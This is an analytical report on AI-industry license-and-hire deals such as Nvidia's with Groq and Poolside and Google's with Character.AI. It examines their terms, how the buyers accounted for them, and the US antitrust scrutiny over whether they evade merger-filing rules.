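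The Act and the FTC's own writing offer some support for this. The Act covers assets acquired "directly or indirectly". In the Federal Register, the FTC said that its drug patent rule didn't limit the "much broader definition of an asset" that applies elsewhere. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal made a related point in a March 2026 letter to Nvidia about its deal with Groq. They argued that once Nvidia had hired Groq's key employees, Groq's technology would fall behind and a license to it would be worth less to anyone else. If that effect were strong enough, the formally non-exclusive license would be exclusive in practice.

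However, the staff's published answers mostly suggest that these deals don't need to be reported. In 2005 the staff asked whether the owner was allowed to use the technology, not whether it was likely to. In their 2026 request for comment, the agencies also ask whether to change the HSR rules to cover these deals, which would be less necessary if the rules clearly covered them already. But according to WilmerHale, the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that the agency was examining whether some of them were reportable.

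Under current guidance, the parties have the better argument for not reporting the deal when the remaining company can still use its technology and sell it to others. That argument weakens as more of the staff leave. Reflection would be a harder case than a startup with a large existing business, because most of its value presumably lies in its researchers and what they have built. If Nvidia hired nearly all of the researchers, Reflection would need a credible plan for using the technology it still owned.

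## How were the earlier license-and-hire deals built?

In most of the earlier license-and-hire deals, the startup's founders left with many of its engineers, and the startup passed much of the license fee on to its investors, who kept their shares. Excluding Nvidia's larger deal with Groq, reported payments for a license and a team ranged from about $400 million to $6 billion. Almost all these figures come from unnamed sources or from documents that reached the press. The main exception is Google's deal with Character.AI, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, described in its annual report.

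The sums below are press figures unless marked otherwise.

| Deal | Sum | License | Who moved | Remaining company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Non-exclusive | Two of three founders, most of 70 staff | Switched from consumers to business customers |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Undisclosed; investors recovered about $414 million | Non-exclusive | Five founders, about two-thirds of staff | About 20 people under a new chief executive |
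| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion in cash (company filing) | Non-exclusive (company filing) | Noam Shazeer and others | Stayed independent |
| Amazon and Covariant, August 2024 | Undisclosed; perhaps $400 million | License to its models | Founders, about a quarter of staff | Kept most of its staff |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.8 billion for 49% of the company | A stake instead | The founder and chief executive | Lost Google and OpenAI as customers |
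| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | License to its technology | Founders, about 40 staff | Cognition bought it within days |
| Nvidia and Enfabrica, September 2025 | Over $900 million in cash and stock | License to its technology | Chief executive and key staff | Stayed independent |
| Nvidia and Poolside, August 2026 | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for shares | Non-exclusive | Job offers to 109 staff | Continues under its founders |

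### Why pay for a license at all?

A company that only wants a startup's engineers could offer them jobs and pay the startup nothing. Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, argues that the license fee is mainly there to buy off legal claims. If the founders leave and take most of the company's value with them, investors may accuse them and the board of breaching their duties to shareholders. With a fee, the board can say that it made a genuine commercial deal, and the investors get something. ("Pracquisition" is short for "practically an acquisition".)

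Albergotti (2024), in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back*, gives a gentler reason. Engineers who may want to start another company don't want to leave their backers with a loss. The backers rarely complain in public, because they would lose future deals if they became known for complaining.

The technology probably isn't secondary in every deal, contrary to both explanations. The startup still owns the engineers' old code and models, so the new employer needs a license if it wants the engineers to continue the same work. Microsoft also had a direct commercial use for the models it licensed from Inflection.

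In a license-and-hire deal, the investors' payout is mostly negotiated. In an ordinary sale, all shareholders are paid for their shares, and venture investors usually have the right to get their money back first and may also have the right to veto the sale. According to Hutchinson, a license-and-hire deal wouldn't usually trigger the standard veto, because formally nobody is selling the company. Investors may therefore start asking for contracts that treat these deals like sales.

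### Microsoft and Inflection

On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the three founders of the chatbot developer Inflection AI. Most of Inflection's 70 employees went with them, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). The third founder, Reid Hoffman, already sat on Microsoft's board.

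Microsoft and Inflection didn't disclose the terms of their deal. Within days, Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes reported in *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff* that Microsoft would pay $650 million, mostly for the right to sell Inflection's models on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* gives the split as $620 million for a non-exclusive license and $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring.

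Those figures leave out what Microsoft pays the people it hired. Suleyman's package includes a salary, performance bonuses and Microsoft stock that vests over ten years, according to Fast Company Middle East. A source with direct knowledge of the deal told the magazine that it was probably worth more than $1 billion including pay. If so, pay was at least a third of the cost.

Inflection told its investors that they would get back more than they invested and could keep their shares. Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* reports a return of 1.5 times the investment for the first major funding round and 1.1 times for the second. The first round raised $225 million and the second $1.3 billion. Paying everyone on those terms would cost about $1.77 billion, nearly three times what Microsoft reportedly paid.

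The reports don't explain the gap. Inflection may have had a lot of cash left, or some of the second-round investors may not have taken the payout. In *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, Hu and Varghese name only Greylock, Dragoneer and "some other investors" as recipients of the fee, which fits the second explanation slightly better.

It is also unclear whether Microsoft was an Inflection shareholder. GeekWire reports that Microsoft had invested in the startup earlier, but Hutchinson quotes Inflection's chief operating officer as saying after the deal that "Microsoft has no investment in our company." Both could be true if Microsoft had given up its shares by then. Fortune (2024), citing Forbes, reported that Microsoft took no stake as part of the deal.

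Inflection moved away from Pi, its consumer chatbot, and became what The Decoder calls an "AI studio", which helps other companies train and adapt models. Hoffman wrote that all the investors would have a "good outcome". The outcome was modest by venture capital standards, since Inflection had raised $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation less than a year earlier, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*.

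### Amazon and Adept

Three months later, Amazon hired David Luan, the chief executive of Adept, and four of his co-founders. Adept built AI agents that operate office software for users. Rohit Prasad, who ran Amazon's artificial general intelligence team, announced the hires in a memo that Amazon gave to GeekWire. He wrote that Amazon was also licensing Adept's agent technology, its models and "a few datasets". The license was non-exclusive.

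The memo mentions only "a few other" hires besides the founders. But Amazon told GeekWire that around 20 people would stay at Adept, and Albergotti puts those who stayed at about a third of the staff. These figures imply a company of about 60 people, while LinkedIn listed around 100, so most of the staff left in either case.

Amazon did not say what it paid. Albergotti's sources said investors who had put $414 million into Adept would roughly get their money back, and the company would receive about $25 million. If Amazon funded both, it paid around $440 million, though Adept may have contributed some of its own cash.

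Amazon did not buy the investors' shares or pay the investors directly. Some of Albergotti's sources said Luan oversaw their repayment. That was an awkward position for someone about to join Amazon, and it shows why a board might worry about the lawsuits Hutchinson describes.

Adept's investors got their money back, a poor result for a company recently valued at $1 billion, but the alternatives may have been worse. Adept said continuing to build its own general models would have meant spending "significant attention on fundraising". It had also explored an outright sale to several companies, including Meta, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*. After the deal, its head of engineering, Zach Brock, became chief executive, and the company concentrated on agents for businesses.

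Amazon said it didn't consider the deal an acquisition because it had no interest in owning Adept's business and technology. Albergotti finds that plausible and thinks Amazon only wanted the people. Prasad's memo is slight evidence that Amazon also wanted the technology, since he expected the license to "accelerate our roadmap" for software agents, though Amazon could have wanted to use the technology without owning it.

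### Google and Character.AI

The facts of Google's deal with Character.AI are the most certain, because Alphabet reported them in its audited accounts for 2024. In August 2024, Google took a non-exclusive license to Character.AI's "then current large language model technology". It paid $2.7 billion in cash, canceled convertible instruments it held in the startup, and hired "certain employees". The words "then current" suggest that the license doesn't cover anything Character.AI developed later.

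The filing corrects some other accounts of the deal. Tunguz, a venture investor, gives the price as $2.5 billion. Hutchinson writes that Google invested directly in Character.AI on top of the license. Alphabet mentions no new investment, and Google gave up a claim that could have turned into shares when it canceled its convertible instruments. Google's financial tie to the startup therefore seems to have weakened.

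The best-known person to move was Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI who had quit Google. Alphabet did not say how many others Google hired. Hutchinson cites an analyst who puts the investors' return at 2.5 times their money, a much higher return than Inflection's or Adept's investors got.

Google may have had little use for the technology itself. Hutchinson quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Google AI staff said they didn't know what the company would do with it. Character.AI stayed independent, but Hutchinson considers it much less valuable without Shazeer and the other engineers who left.

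### Amazon and Covariant

In the same month, Amazon hired the founders of Covariant, which develops AI for robots, and licensed its models for use in Amazon's warehouses. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to *Amazon Boosted by Covariant*.

Fast AI Jobs' *The Acqui-Hire Map* puts the price at about $400 million and says that a quarter of the staff moved. The site lists the news outlets it drew on but doesn't tie the price to any of them, so it is the least reliable sum in the table. If the staff figure is right, Covariant lost its leaders but kept far more of its workforce than Inflection or Adept did.

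### Google and Windsurf

In July 2025, Google paid $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, and hired its founders and core team. According to Fast AI Jobs, the hires were the chief executive, Varun Mohan, and about 40 others.

This deal became known mainly for how it treated the employees who stayed behind. The venture capital firm Founder Collective writes in *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires* that the founders got jobs at Google, the investors got cash, and recent employees got nothing. The recent hires presumably missed out because their stock hadn't vested. Within days, another AI coding company, Cognition, rescued them by buying what was left of Windsurf.

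The people a buyer hires in a license-and-hire deal can earn far more than colleagues who hold the same kind of shares, because part of their reward comes as pay from the buyer. In an outright purchase, the buyer pays all shareholders on the same terms, whether or not it wants to employ them.

Cognition's purchase of Windsurf also shows that the company left after a license-and-hire deal can still be worth buying. Windsurf presumably kept the right to use its own technology, because Cognition would otherwise have had little reason to buy the company. This suggests that the license was non-exclusive.

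Google has continued to make such deals. In January 2026 it licensed technology from Hume AI and hired its chief executive and seven engineers for an undisclosed sum, according to Fast AI Jobs. In August 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Google was in talks with Mechanize, which trains AI agents to write software. *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) also describes a proposal, not a signed agreement.

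### Deals in which the buyer also holds shares

Nvidia already owns part of Reflection, so the closest precedents may be the deals in which the buyer was also a shareholder.

#### Meta and Scale AI

Meta's June 2025 deal with Scale AI is better seen as a variant of the license-and-hire deal, because Meta's money bought shares. Scale labels and prepares the data AI developers use to train models. Tunguz reports that Meta bought 49% of the company for $14.8 billion, which implies a total value of about $30 billion. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta.

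Hutchinson calls this a "friendlier" version for investors, because Meta now shares their interest in how Scale does. But the stake also drove customers away. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Google, which had been Scale's largest client, and OpenAI ended their contracts because they feared that Meta, their competitor, would get their proprietary information.

The stake is far above the 10% limit for passive investments, so the need for an HSR Act filing depends mainly on whether the shares have voting rights.

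#### Nvidia and Enfabrica

Nvidia was already an investor in Enfabrica, which designs networking chips, when it hired the chief executive, Rochan Sankar, and other key employees in September 2025. It agreed to spend more than $900 million in cash and stock on the hiring and a license to the startup's technology. Hutchinson says it is unknown how much went to the new employees and how much to the company. Enfabrica's investors, who had put in roughly $260 million, and its remaining staff shared in the license fee, but Hutchinson says they received much less than they would have from a full purchase.

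#### Nvidia and Poolside

The largest license-and-hire deal of 2026 with reported terms is Nvidia's agreement with Poolside, which develops coding models. The terms come from a letter Poolside sent its investors. The $6 billion license is non-exclusive and covers Model Factory, Poolside's model-building software. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software* reports that Nvidia offered jobs to 109 Poolside employees who worked on Laguna, Poolside's open model. They are to work on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models.

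Poolside's three founders are staying, and Nvidia is investing another $1 billion in the company. Dina reports that Poolside plans to distribute the whole $6 billion license fee to its investors by the end of 2027. The investors will also keep their shares in the company, which Nvidia's investment values at $12 billion before the new money. 杨 reports in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工* that this valuation excludes the license fee.

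On paper, this is far better than what Inflection's or Adept's investors got. The $12 billion also matches the valuation Poolside was seeking from investors ten months earlier, according to Reuters' *Nvidia to invest up to $1 billion in AI startup Poolside* (2025). Taken literally, the figure implies that Poolside could lose the people who built its model without losing any value.

The $12 billion may reflect how the two companies divided up Nvidia's payment as much as what Poolside is now worth. Nvidia is the investor as well as the licensee, so the price doesn't show what an outsider would pay. Poolside was also short of time. Augment's *What Nvidia Buys Without Buying the Company* reports that Poolside, by its own account, had six weeks to raise $2 billion.

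At that valuation, $1 billion buys about 7.7% of Poolside, on top of any shares Nvidia already had. Nvidia's likely stake in Reflection, between 3% and 10%, is much closer to this than to Meta's 49% of Scale.

### How buyers recorded the deals in their accounts

Alphabet reported the Character.AI deal under "Business Combinations", the same heading companies use for outright acquisitions. The US accounting standard, ASC 805, applies when a company gains control of a business. Under the standard, a business can be a group of people and the technology they work on, even if it isn't a legal entity, as long as together they can produce something. A buyer can gain control of it by contract, without buying shares.

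So Alphabet must have concluded that what Google got from Character.AI was a business, presumably the team it hired plus the technology it licensed. This doesn't mean that Google controlled the remaining company.

#### What the numbers show

Alphabet recorded $413 million of intangible assets and $2.7 billion of goodwill from the deal. Intangible assets are nonphysical assets that the buyer can identify and value separately, such as a license. Goodwill is the rest of the price. Under the accounting standard, a buyer can't list a newly acquired workforce as a separate asset, so its value is included in goodwill.

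The two amounts add up to about $3.1 billion, which is $0.4 billion more than Google paid in cash. The difference is presumably the value of the convertible instruments that Google canceled. If so, the deal cost Google about $3.1 billion, not the $2.7 billion that most accounts give. That figure also excludes future salaries and stock awards, which companies record as expenses as employees earn them.

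Goodwill made up about 87% of the total, so the license can account for at most 13% of what Google gave up, even though the contract was formally a license agreement. This is the best evidence for Hutchinson's view that the buyer is mostly paying for people. It isn't conclusive, because goodwill also includes any benefit Google expected from combining the team with its own business. Language models also lose value quickly, so a low figure for the license doesn't necessarily mean the technology was useless.

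Alphabet added that the goodwill is tax-deductible. A buyer can usually deduct goodwill after buying a business's assets, but not after simply buying a company's shares. Google therefore seems to have treated the deal much like an asset purchase for tax as well as accounting.

#### Why this doesn't settle the antitrust question

A non-exclusive license plainly can be an asset under the accounting standard, ASC 805, even though FTC staff don't treat it as one under the HSR Act. ASC 805 is meant to show a company's investors what its money bought. The test under the HSR Act is whether the company acquired "assets or stock", as Ferguson, the FTC chairman, put it in remarks quoted in Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire*.

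The two tests can also give opposite results. A company that buys a single patent for $1 billion may well have to report the asset purchase to the antitrust agencies, even though a lone patent isn't a business under ASC 805. Buying 15% of another company's voting shares can also require a filing without giving the buyer control.

The accounts could still matter as evidence. If Google argued that the hiring and the license were separate contracts, an agency could reply that Alphabet's accountants had treated them as a single business. The agency would also have to persuade a court that such a business counts as an asset under the Act.

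Other buyers may have recorded their deals differently. If nearly all the value of a deal lies in one identifiable asset, such as the license, ASC 805 treats the deal as a purchase of that asset and the buyer records no goodwill. A buyer would ordinarily record a minority stake like Meta's as an investment. The press reports on the Inflection, Adept and Covariant deals don't mention how Microsoft and Amazon recorded them.

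### What the deals share and where they differ

The buyer did not take a majority of the startup's shares in any of these deals. The deals otherwise vary more than the common label suggests.

At least one founder left in every deal except Poolside's, and the chief executive usually left. Poolside's founders are staying to run a company that has licensed out its main software and may lose 109 employees. The share of employees who moved ranges from about a quarter at Covariant to nearly all at Inflection.

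Hutchinson points out that later investors do worse in license-and-hire deals because they buy in at or near the startup's highest valuation and count on a sale or stock market listing above it. According to an analyst Hutchinson quotes, Inflection's first-round investors earned about 25% a year and its second-round investors about 14%. The 14% return is respectable only because those investors got their money back so quickly.

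The price per employee has risen sharply. Microsoft paid Inflection roughly $10 million for each employee it hired, and Google paid Windsurf about $60 million for each one it hired. Nvidia is paying Poolside about $55 million for each job offer. These ratios are crude because most of the money goes to investors and some of it pays for technology. They also leave out the employees' own pay.

The companies left after these deals have had very different prospects. Adept had about 20 people and roughly $25 million to start again. Windsurf had a product that another company wanted to buy within days. Poolside will have its founders, a new $1 billion from Nvidia, and the right to keep using the software it licensed out.

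## What did Nvidia agree with Groq, and what is the Justice Department investigating?

In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay about $17 billion for a non-exclusive license to chip startup Groq's technology, and hired Groq's founder and other staff. That is more than Meta paid for 49% of Scale AI and nearly three times the license fee Nvidia later agreed to pay Poolside. According to the New York Times, the Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal this way to avoid antitrust review.

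### How far Groq competed with Nvidia

Groq designs chips, which it calls language processing units, only for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) can both train models and run them. Groq also sells access to its chips through a cloud service, GroqCloud.

Democratic senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026), who wrote to Nvidia about the deal, called Groq an "emerging competitive threat". Some of their evidence comes from Groq and one of its investors, who both have a reason to promote the company. The investor claimed in 2024 that customers found Groq's chips much faster and cheaper than Nvidia's, and Groq claims on its website that they use up to ten times less energy. The senators' better evidence is a Reuters report that OpenAI, which had no such reason to promote Groq, was considering its chips for some kinds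 of inference.

The senators also put Nvidia's share of the market for high-end data center GPUs at roughly 90%, but that figure doesn't measure its position against Groq, which doesn't make GPUs. Nvidia dominates training but faces "heated competition" in inference, including from AMD, according to Kaohoon International's *Nvidia Licences Groq Chip Technology to Accelerate AI Inference Push*. IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025) notes that Nvidia had already designed its Blackwell systems for both training and inference. Groq was therefore a rival to Nvidia in inference but no threat to it in training.

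The two companies' products may also have complemented each other. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told employees that the company planned to build Groq's "low-latency processors" (chips that respond with little delay) into its own systems to handle a wider range of work. That suggests Groq's chips did something better than Nvidia's. The deal could therefore look like Nvidia buying technology it lacked, but the same advantage might have led customers to switch to Groq.

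### What the two companies agreed

Groq announced the agreement on December 24, 2025. Jonathan Ross, its founder and chief executive, and Sunny Madra, its president, would join Nvidia with other team members to "help advance and scale the licensed technology". Groq would stay independent and keep running GroqCloud, with Simon Edwards as its new chief executive. The announcement did not include the price or how many staff would leave.

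Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) also lists what Nvidia did not buy: "No customer contracts, existing products, or equity interests". The deal therefore gave Nvidia no shares in Groq, unlike Meta's deal with Scale AI.

Nvidia also completed the deal quickly. It hired the Groq employees in December and closed by January 25, 2026, the end of its fiscal year. A purchase of this size would normally have required an HSR filing and a 30-day wait. These filings are confidential, but the timing suggests that Nvidia didn't make one.

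### Why some reports say $20 billion

The $20 billion figure comes from CNBC's report on the day of the announcement. Nvidia's annual report gives a lower total of $17 billion, which Reuters also uses. It consists of $13.0 billion at closing and $4 billion more within a year, including interest.

| What Nvidia paid or owed | Amount | How Nvidia recorded it | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at closing | $13.0 billion | Goodwill | $14.4 billion |
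| Later payments, without future interest | $3.9 billion | Developed technology | $2.5 billion |
| Total | $16.9 billion | Total | $16.9 billion |

By July 26, 2026, Nvidia had paid another $2.9 billion and still owed $986 million, according to the quarterly report it filed in August (Nvidia, 2026). The last payment should be due around the end of the year.

The $20 billion figure stayed in use after Nvidia had published its own lower one. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reported the numbers from the annual report on February 25. Three weeks later, the senators still wrote that Nvidia would pay $20 billion, and Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's $20 Billion Groq Deal Queried by Warren, Blumenthal* (2026) gave the same figure.

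CNBC may still have been right. The price in Nvidia's accounts wouldn't include pay for future work, so the $3 billion difference could be stock and bonuses for the people Nvidia hired. That is a guess, since Nvidia's accounts don't list such awards separately. $17 billion is the figure to use for the license and whatever else Nvidia counted as part of the price.

### What Nvidia's accounts show about the deal

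Goodwill makes up about 85% of the total, close to the 87% in Alphabet's accounts for Character.AI. Nvidia, like Alphabet, must therefore have concluded that the people and the license together were a business.

Nvidia is more open than Alphabet about what the goodwill represents, attributing most of it to "the workforce and future development of the licensed technology". Most of the $17 billion therefore paid for the engineers and what they would build next, and only $2.5 billion paid for the existing technology.

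That split matters for the argument that anyone else can still license Groq's technology. At most, another chip company could get from Groq what Nvidia valued at $2.5 billion, without the team or the improvements it makes at Nvidia.

However, the $2.5 billion may well be too low. Nvidia valued the technology by estimating what it would cost to recreate, but a good chip design can earn far more than it cost to develop. A higher value for the technology would leave less of the price as goodwill.

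edgar.tools' *NVIDIA CORP* shows that Nvidia's cash flow statement lists the $13 billion on a separate line, labeled "Groq, Inc.", rather than under "Acquisitions, net of cash acquired". The separate line fits the position that Nvidia didn't acquire Groq, but the goodwill fits it less well. Neither entry determines whether Nvidia had to file.

### What happened to Groq's technology and customers

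On March 16, 2026, within three months of the deal, Nvidia announced an inference processor that uses Groq's technology. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office's *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA's $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt* (2026) puts the gain in speed at up to 35 times. If Nvidia had bought Groq and faced a merger investigation of average length, the investigation would have had about six months left at that point.

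Groq seems to have lost its chance to supply OpenAI. According to the Reuters report that the senators cite, Groq's talks with OpenAI were "shut down" after the announcement. OpenAI later agreed to use 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. The senators' letter says only that this agreement came after the talks ended. Their press release says it came "As a result", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports, because OpenAI might have bought the capacity from Nvidia anyway. But a customer choosing chips for several years ahead would have good reason to avoid a supplier that had just lost its founder and president.

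The senators also questioned the future of a partnership with the Department of Energy that Groq had announced six days before the Nvidia deal. They had no evidence that the partnership had ended.

Less is public about the rest of the business. GroqCloud can keep serving customers on the chips Groq already has, and Nvidia did not take over any of its customer contracts. Designing the next generation of chips would be harder. Groq could hire new engineers with whatever part of Nvidia's money doesn't go to investors, but it would be competing against a much richer company that employs its former designers and has a license to their work.

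### The senators' letter

Warren and Blumenthal sent their letter on March 19, 2026. They argued that Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name" and seemed to have structured the deal to escape review.

Their best point is that a Groq license will lose value for everyone except Nvidia as the technology falls behind. Nvidia's description of its goodwill supports this, since Nvidia expected much of the value to come from future development.

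Other parts of the letter are weaker. The senators quoted CNBC as saying the deal would give Nvidia "all of Groq's assets", but according to Nvidia's annual report, the deal excludes customer contracts and existing products. They also quoted an analyst who thought the deal's structure was meant to "keep the fiction of competition alive", but an outside analyst's opinion isn't evidence of what Nvidia's executives intended.

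The senators asked Nvidia to answer by April 3. They wanted to know:

- why Nvidia had not simply bought Groq, and whether it had wanted to avoid antitrust scrutiny
- what share of Groq's workforce it had hired or would hire
- who would own the chip designs, and whether other companies could still license them

As FTC staff have used the term, a non-exclusive license can still bar the owner from licensing anyone else. The word "non-exclusive" in Groq's announcement therefore doesn't prove that Nvidia's rivals can get a license. That depends on the contract, and neither company's public description of it includes this detail.

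Reuters' later coverage of the investigation doesn't mention a reply to the senators. They addressed their letter to Huang, who has since resigned. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia held its first earnings call without him in November.

### The investigation

The New York Times reported the investigation on September 9, 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to Reuters' summary of that report, *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), the DOJ opened the investigation shortly after the December announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The DOJ could fine Nvidia if it finds the company mishandled the deal, but is unlikely to try to unwind the deal.

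The DOJ and Groq did not immediately respond to Reuters, which contacted them outside business hours. Nvidia responded and did not deny that there was an investigation, but the details come from the newspaper's two unnamed sources.

An earlier version of the Reuters story called the request a "formal demand", but neither version specifies the type. It may be a civil investigative demand, the DOJ's usual way of compelling a company to hand over documents when no merger filing is pending.

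Nvidia disclosed in its August quarterly report, filed two weeks before the story, that it continues to receive "broad requests for information" from competition authorities in the United States and elsewhere about its chip sales, its investments and its agreements with model developers. The disclosure is general and doesn't mention Groq by name.

The senators and a colleague called for an investigation of the Groq deal in February 2026. The DOJ had apparently started its investigation by then, so their call probably didn't prompt it, if the Times has the timing right.

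#### Why a fine points to a missed filing

The possibility of a fine suggests that the investigation, as described, is mainly about whether Nvidia should have reported the deal, and less about whether the deal harmed competition. The HSR Act allows daily penalties for failing to report a deal, but Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans anticompetitive acquisitions, provides for no fines. The DOJ could still pursue both issues.

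If Nvidia should have filed and the violation began on the day of the announcement, its maximum penalty would have reached about $18.4 million by December 5, 2026, or roughly 0.1% of the price. Groq could owe up to the same amount. A finding that deals like this one need a filing would matter far more to Nvidia than the penalty, because it would affect Poolside and any similar deal with Reflection.

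The DOJ is also under little time pressure. In an ordinary merger review, the companies push for an answer because they are waiting to close, but Nvidia already has the staff and the technology, so a slow investigation does it little harm. No outcome seems to have become public by early December 2026.

### How strong is Nvidia's defense?

Nvidia's spokesperson called the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed" and said it promotes innovation, rewards entrepreneurs and benefits consumers. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, points out that the statement defends the deal's result without explaining its structure.

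Stanciuc outlines a defense Nvidia could make: the license is non-exclusive, Groq still exists, and engineers are free to change jobs. She thinks the DOJ may struggle because antitrust law generally depends on whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive license doesn't transfer control. She may be right that the DOJ will struggle, but her reason isn't quite right, since purchases of assets and minority stakes can also require a filing. The harder problem for the DOJ is that, under the FTC staff's published views, neither the license nor the employees count as an asset.

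To get around that, the DOJ would probably rely on the rule against structuring a deal to avoid filing. Whether that rule applies depends on both Nvidia's purpose and the deal's substance.

Nvidia could argue that it chose this structure because it didn't want GroqCloud, Groq's cloud business. Many of Nvidia's largest customers are cloud companies, and it might not have wanted to compete with them using a second kind of chip. That is a sensible reason not to buy all of Groq, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia licensed the chip designs instead of buying them without the cloud business. Buying the designs would have required an antitrust filing. Nvidia could answer that Groq needed to keep the designs to run its cloud, although a buyer could have licensed them back to Groq. Nvidia's internal documents from late 2025 would be much better evidence of its purpose than either argument.

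On substance, Groq is a relatively good case for Nvidia in one respect, because the remaining company has customers, a working product and a use for its own technology. Its license therefore looks less like a formality than one granted by a startup with nothing left to sell. Nvidia also bought no shares and had nobody hold any on its behalf, unlike Canon when it bought Toshiba's medical business.

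The DOJ's best answer is that Groq mattered to competition mainly as a designer of future chips, which is a different business from selling computing time on existing ones. If Edwards can rebuild the design team, or another chip maker takes a license and brings out a competing product, Nvidia's description of the deal will look fair. If Groq ends up only running GroqCloud on aging hardware, Nvidia will have removed a rival chip designer without buying any of its shares.

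## How have US antitrust agencies responded to these deals in general?

By early December 2026, the FTC and the DOJ had reportedly looked into at least four license-and-hire deals, including Nvidia's with Groq, but no court challenge to any of them had become public. During 2026, FTC officials began to say publicly that companies might be using these deals to avoid merger review. The agencies also asked the public whether the filing rules should cover such deals, but had not proposed a rule.

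### The inquiries of 2024 and 2025

In June 2024, less than three months after Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid a merger review. The next month, Reuters reported that the FTC had informally asked Amazon for details of its deal with Adept. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that the DOJ was examining whether Google had structured its agreement with Character.AI to avoid review. The first two inquiries became public under President Biden and the third under President Trump.

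None of the three has a publicly known outcome. US agencies had taken no enforcement action against any deal of this kind by mid-2026, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). The law firm suggests the agencies may think a challenge would be difficult without evidence that the parties deliberately avoided filing. That is plausible, but an agency can also close an investigation quietly or leave it open long after the deal has closed.

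The trade group CCIA (2026) argues that the FTC has twice used its broadest investigative powers in this area and found no systemic problem. In 2020, the FTC ordered five large technology companies to describe acquisitions made between 2010 and 2019 without a premerger filing, and its report covered more than 600 of these deals. In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers.

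Neither study provides much evidence about license-and-hire deals. The first covers a period that ended more than four years before the Inflection deal. The second is about arrangements such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, in which the developer keeps its staff and continues to build models.

### What FTC officials said in 2026

Two FTC commissioners raised the subject on consecutive days in January. On January 15, Mark Meador warned a conference in California against using "creative deal structures" to avoid notifying the agencies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The phrase isn't in the published text of his speech, *Keynote Address* (Meador, 2026), so he may have added it while speaking. In the text, he wrote more cautiously that firms "may be attempting" to structure hiring arrangements to avoid a formal review.

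Meador also argued that enforcers don't need to stretch the law for these deals, because they can look past a deal's form and ask whether it harms competition. That approach works for a case under Section 7 of the Clayton Act but helps less with the duty to file, which doesn't depend on whether the deal is harmful.

The next day, FTC chairman Ferguson said on Bloomberg Television that the agency was "beginning to examine" the deals to make sure they weren't an attempt to get around merger review (Bloomberg Law, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). According to WilmerHale, he said the FTC couldn't write a "one-size-fits-all rule" on when the deals need a filing but might issue guidance "in the coming months". No guidance seems to have appeared by early December.

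On March 23, in a second speech titled *Antitrust for Digital Markets*, Meador (2026) stressed that outsiders need a confidential way to alert the FTC to these deals. Without a filing, it has to rely on the press, or on rivals, customers and former employees who are willing to talk.

Three days later, the FTC's top antitrust official said that reverse acquihires appear to be designed solely to avoid the reporting requirements (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). The official was presumably Daniel Guarnera, who runs the FTC's Bureau of Competition. This comes close to accusing the companies of breaking the law, since FTC rules forbid structuring a deal for that purpose. But the remark was about these deals in general, and "solely" is hard to defend for all of them. Amazon, for instance, had a believable reason not to want the rest of Adept.

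In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the FTC had "gotten better about finding out about them early". He didn't explain how. Staff can then ask for information and judge whether the arrangement resembles a merger. Early warning is a poor substitute for a filing, though, because the parties don't have to wait while staff review the deal. Nvidia, for example, closed its Groq deal about a month after announcing it.

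Ferguson added that the FTC was "actively studying" whether its existing tools were sufficient. That statement is somewhat at odds with the remark from March, and a company accused of missing a filing could quote it as evidence that the law was unclear.

### What the agencies asked the public

On March 25, 2026, the FTC and the DOJ published a request for comment with 24 questions about merger filings. In it, the agencies reported an "uptick" in unreported deals that "have the practical effect of eliminating a market participant". According to the FTC, some of these deals combined a license with hiring and left the "Acquired Person" intact "but not competitively viable". "Acquired person" is the filing rules' term for the selling side, so the agencies were describing these deals as acquisitions, although the companies say they aren't.

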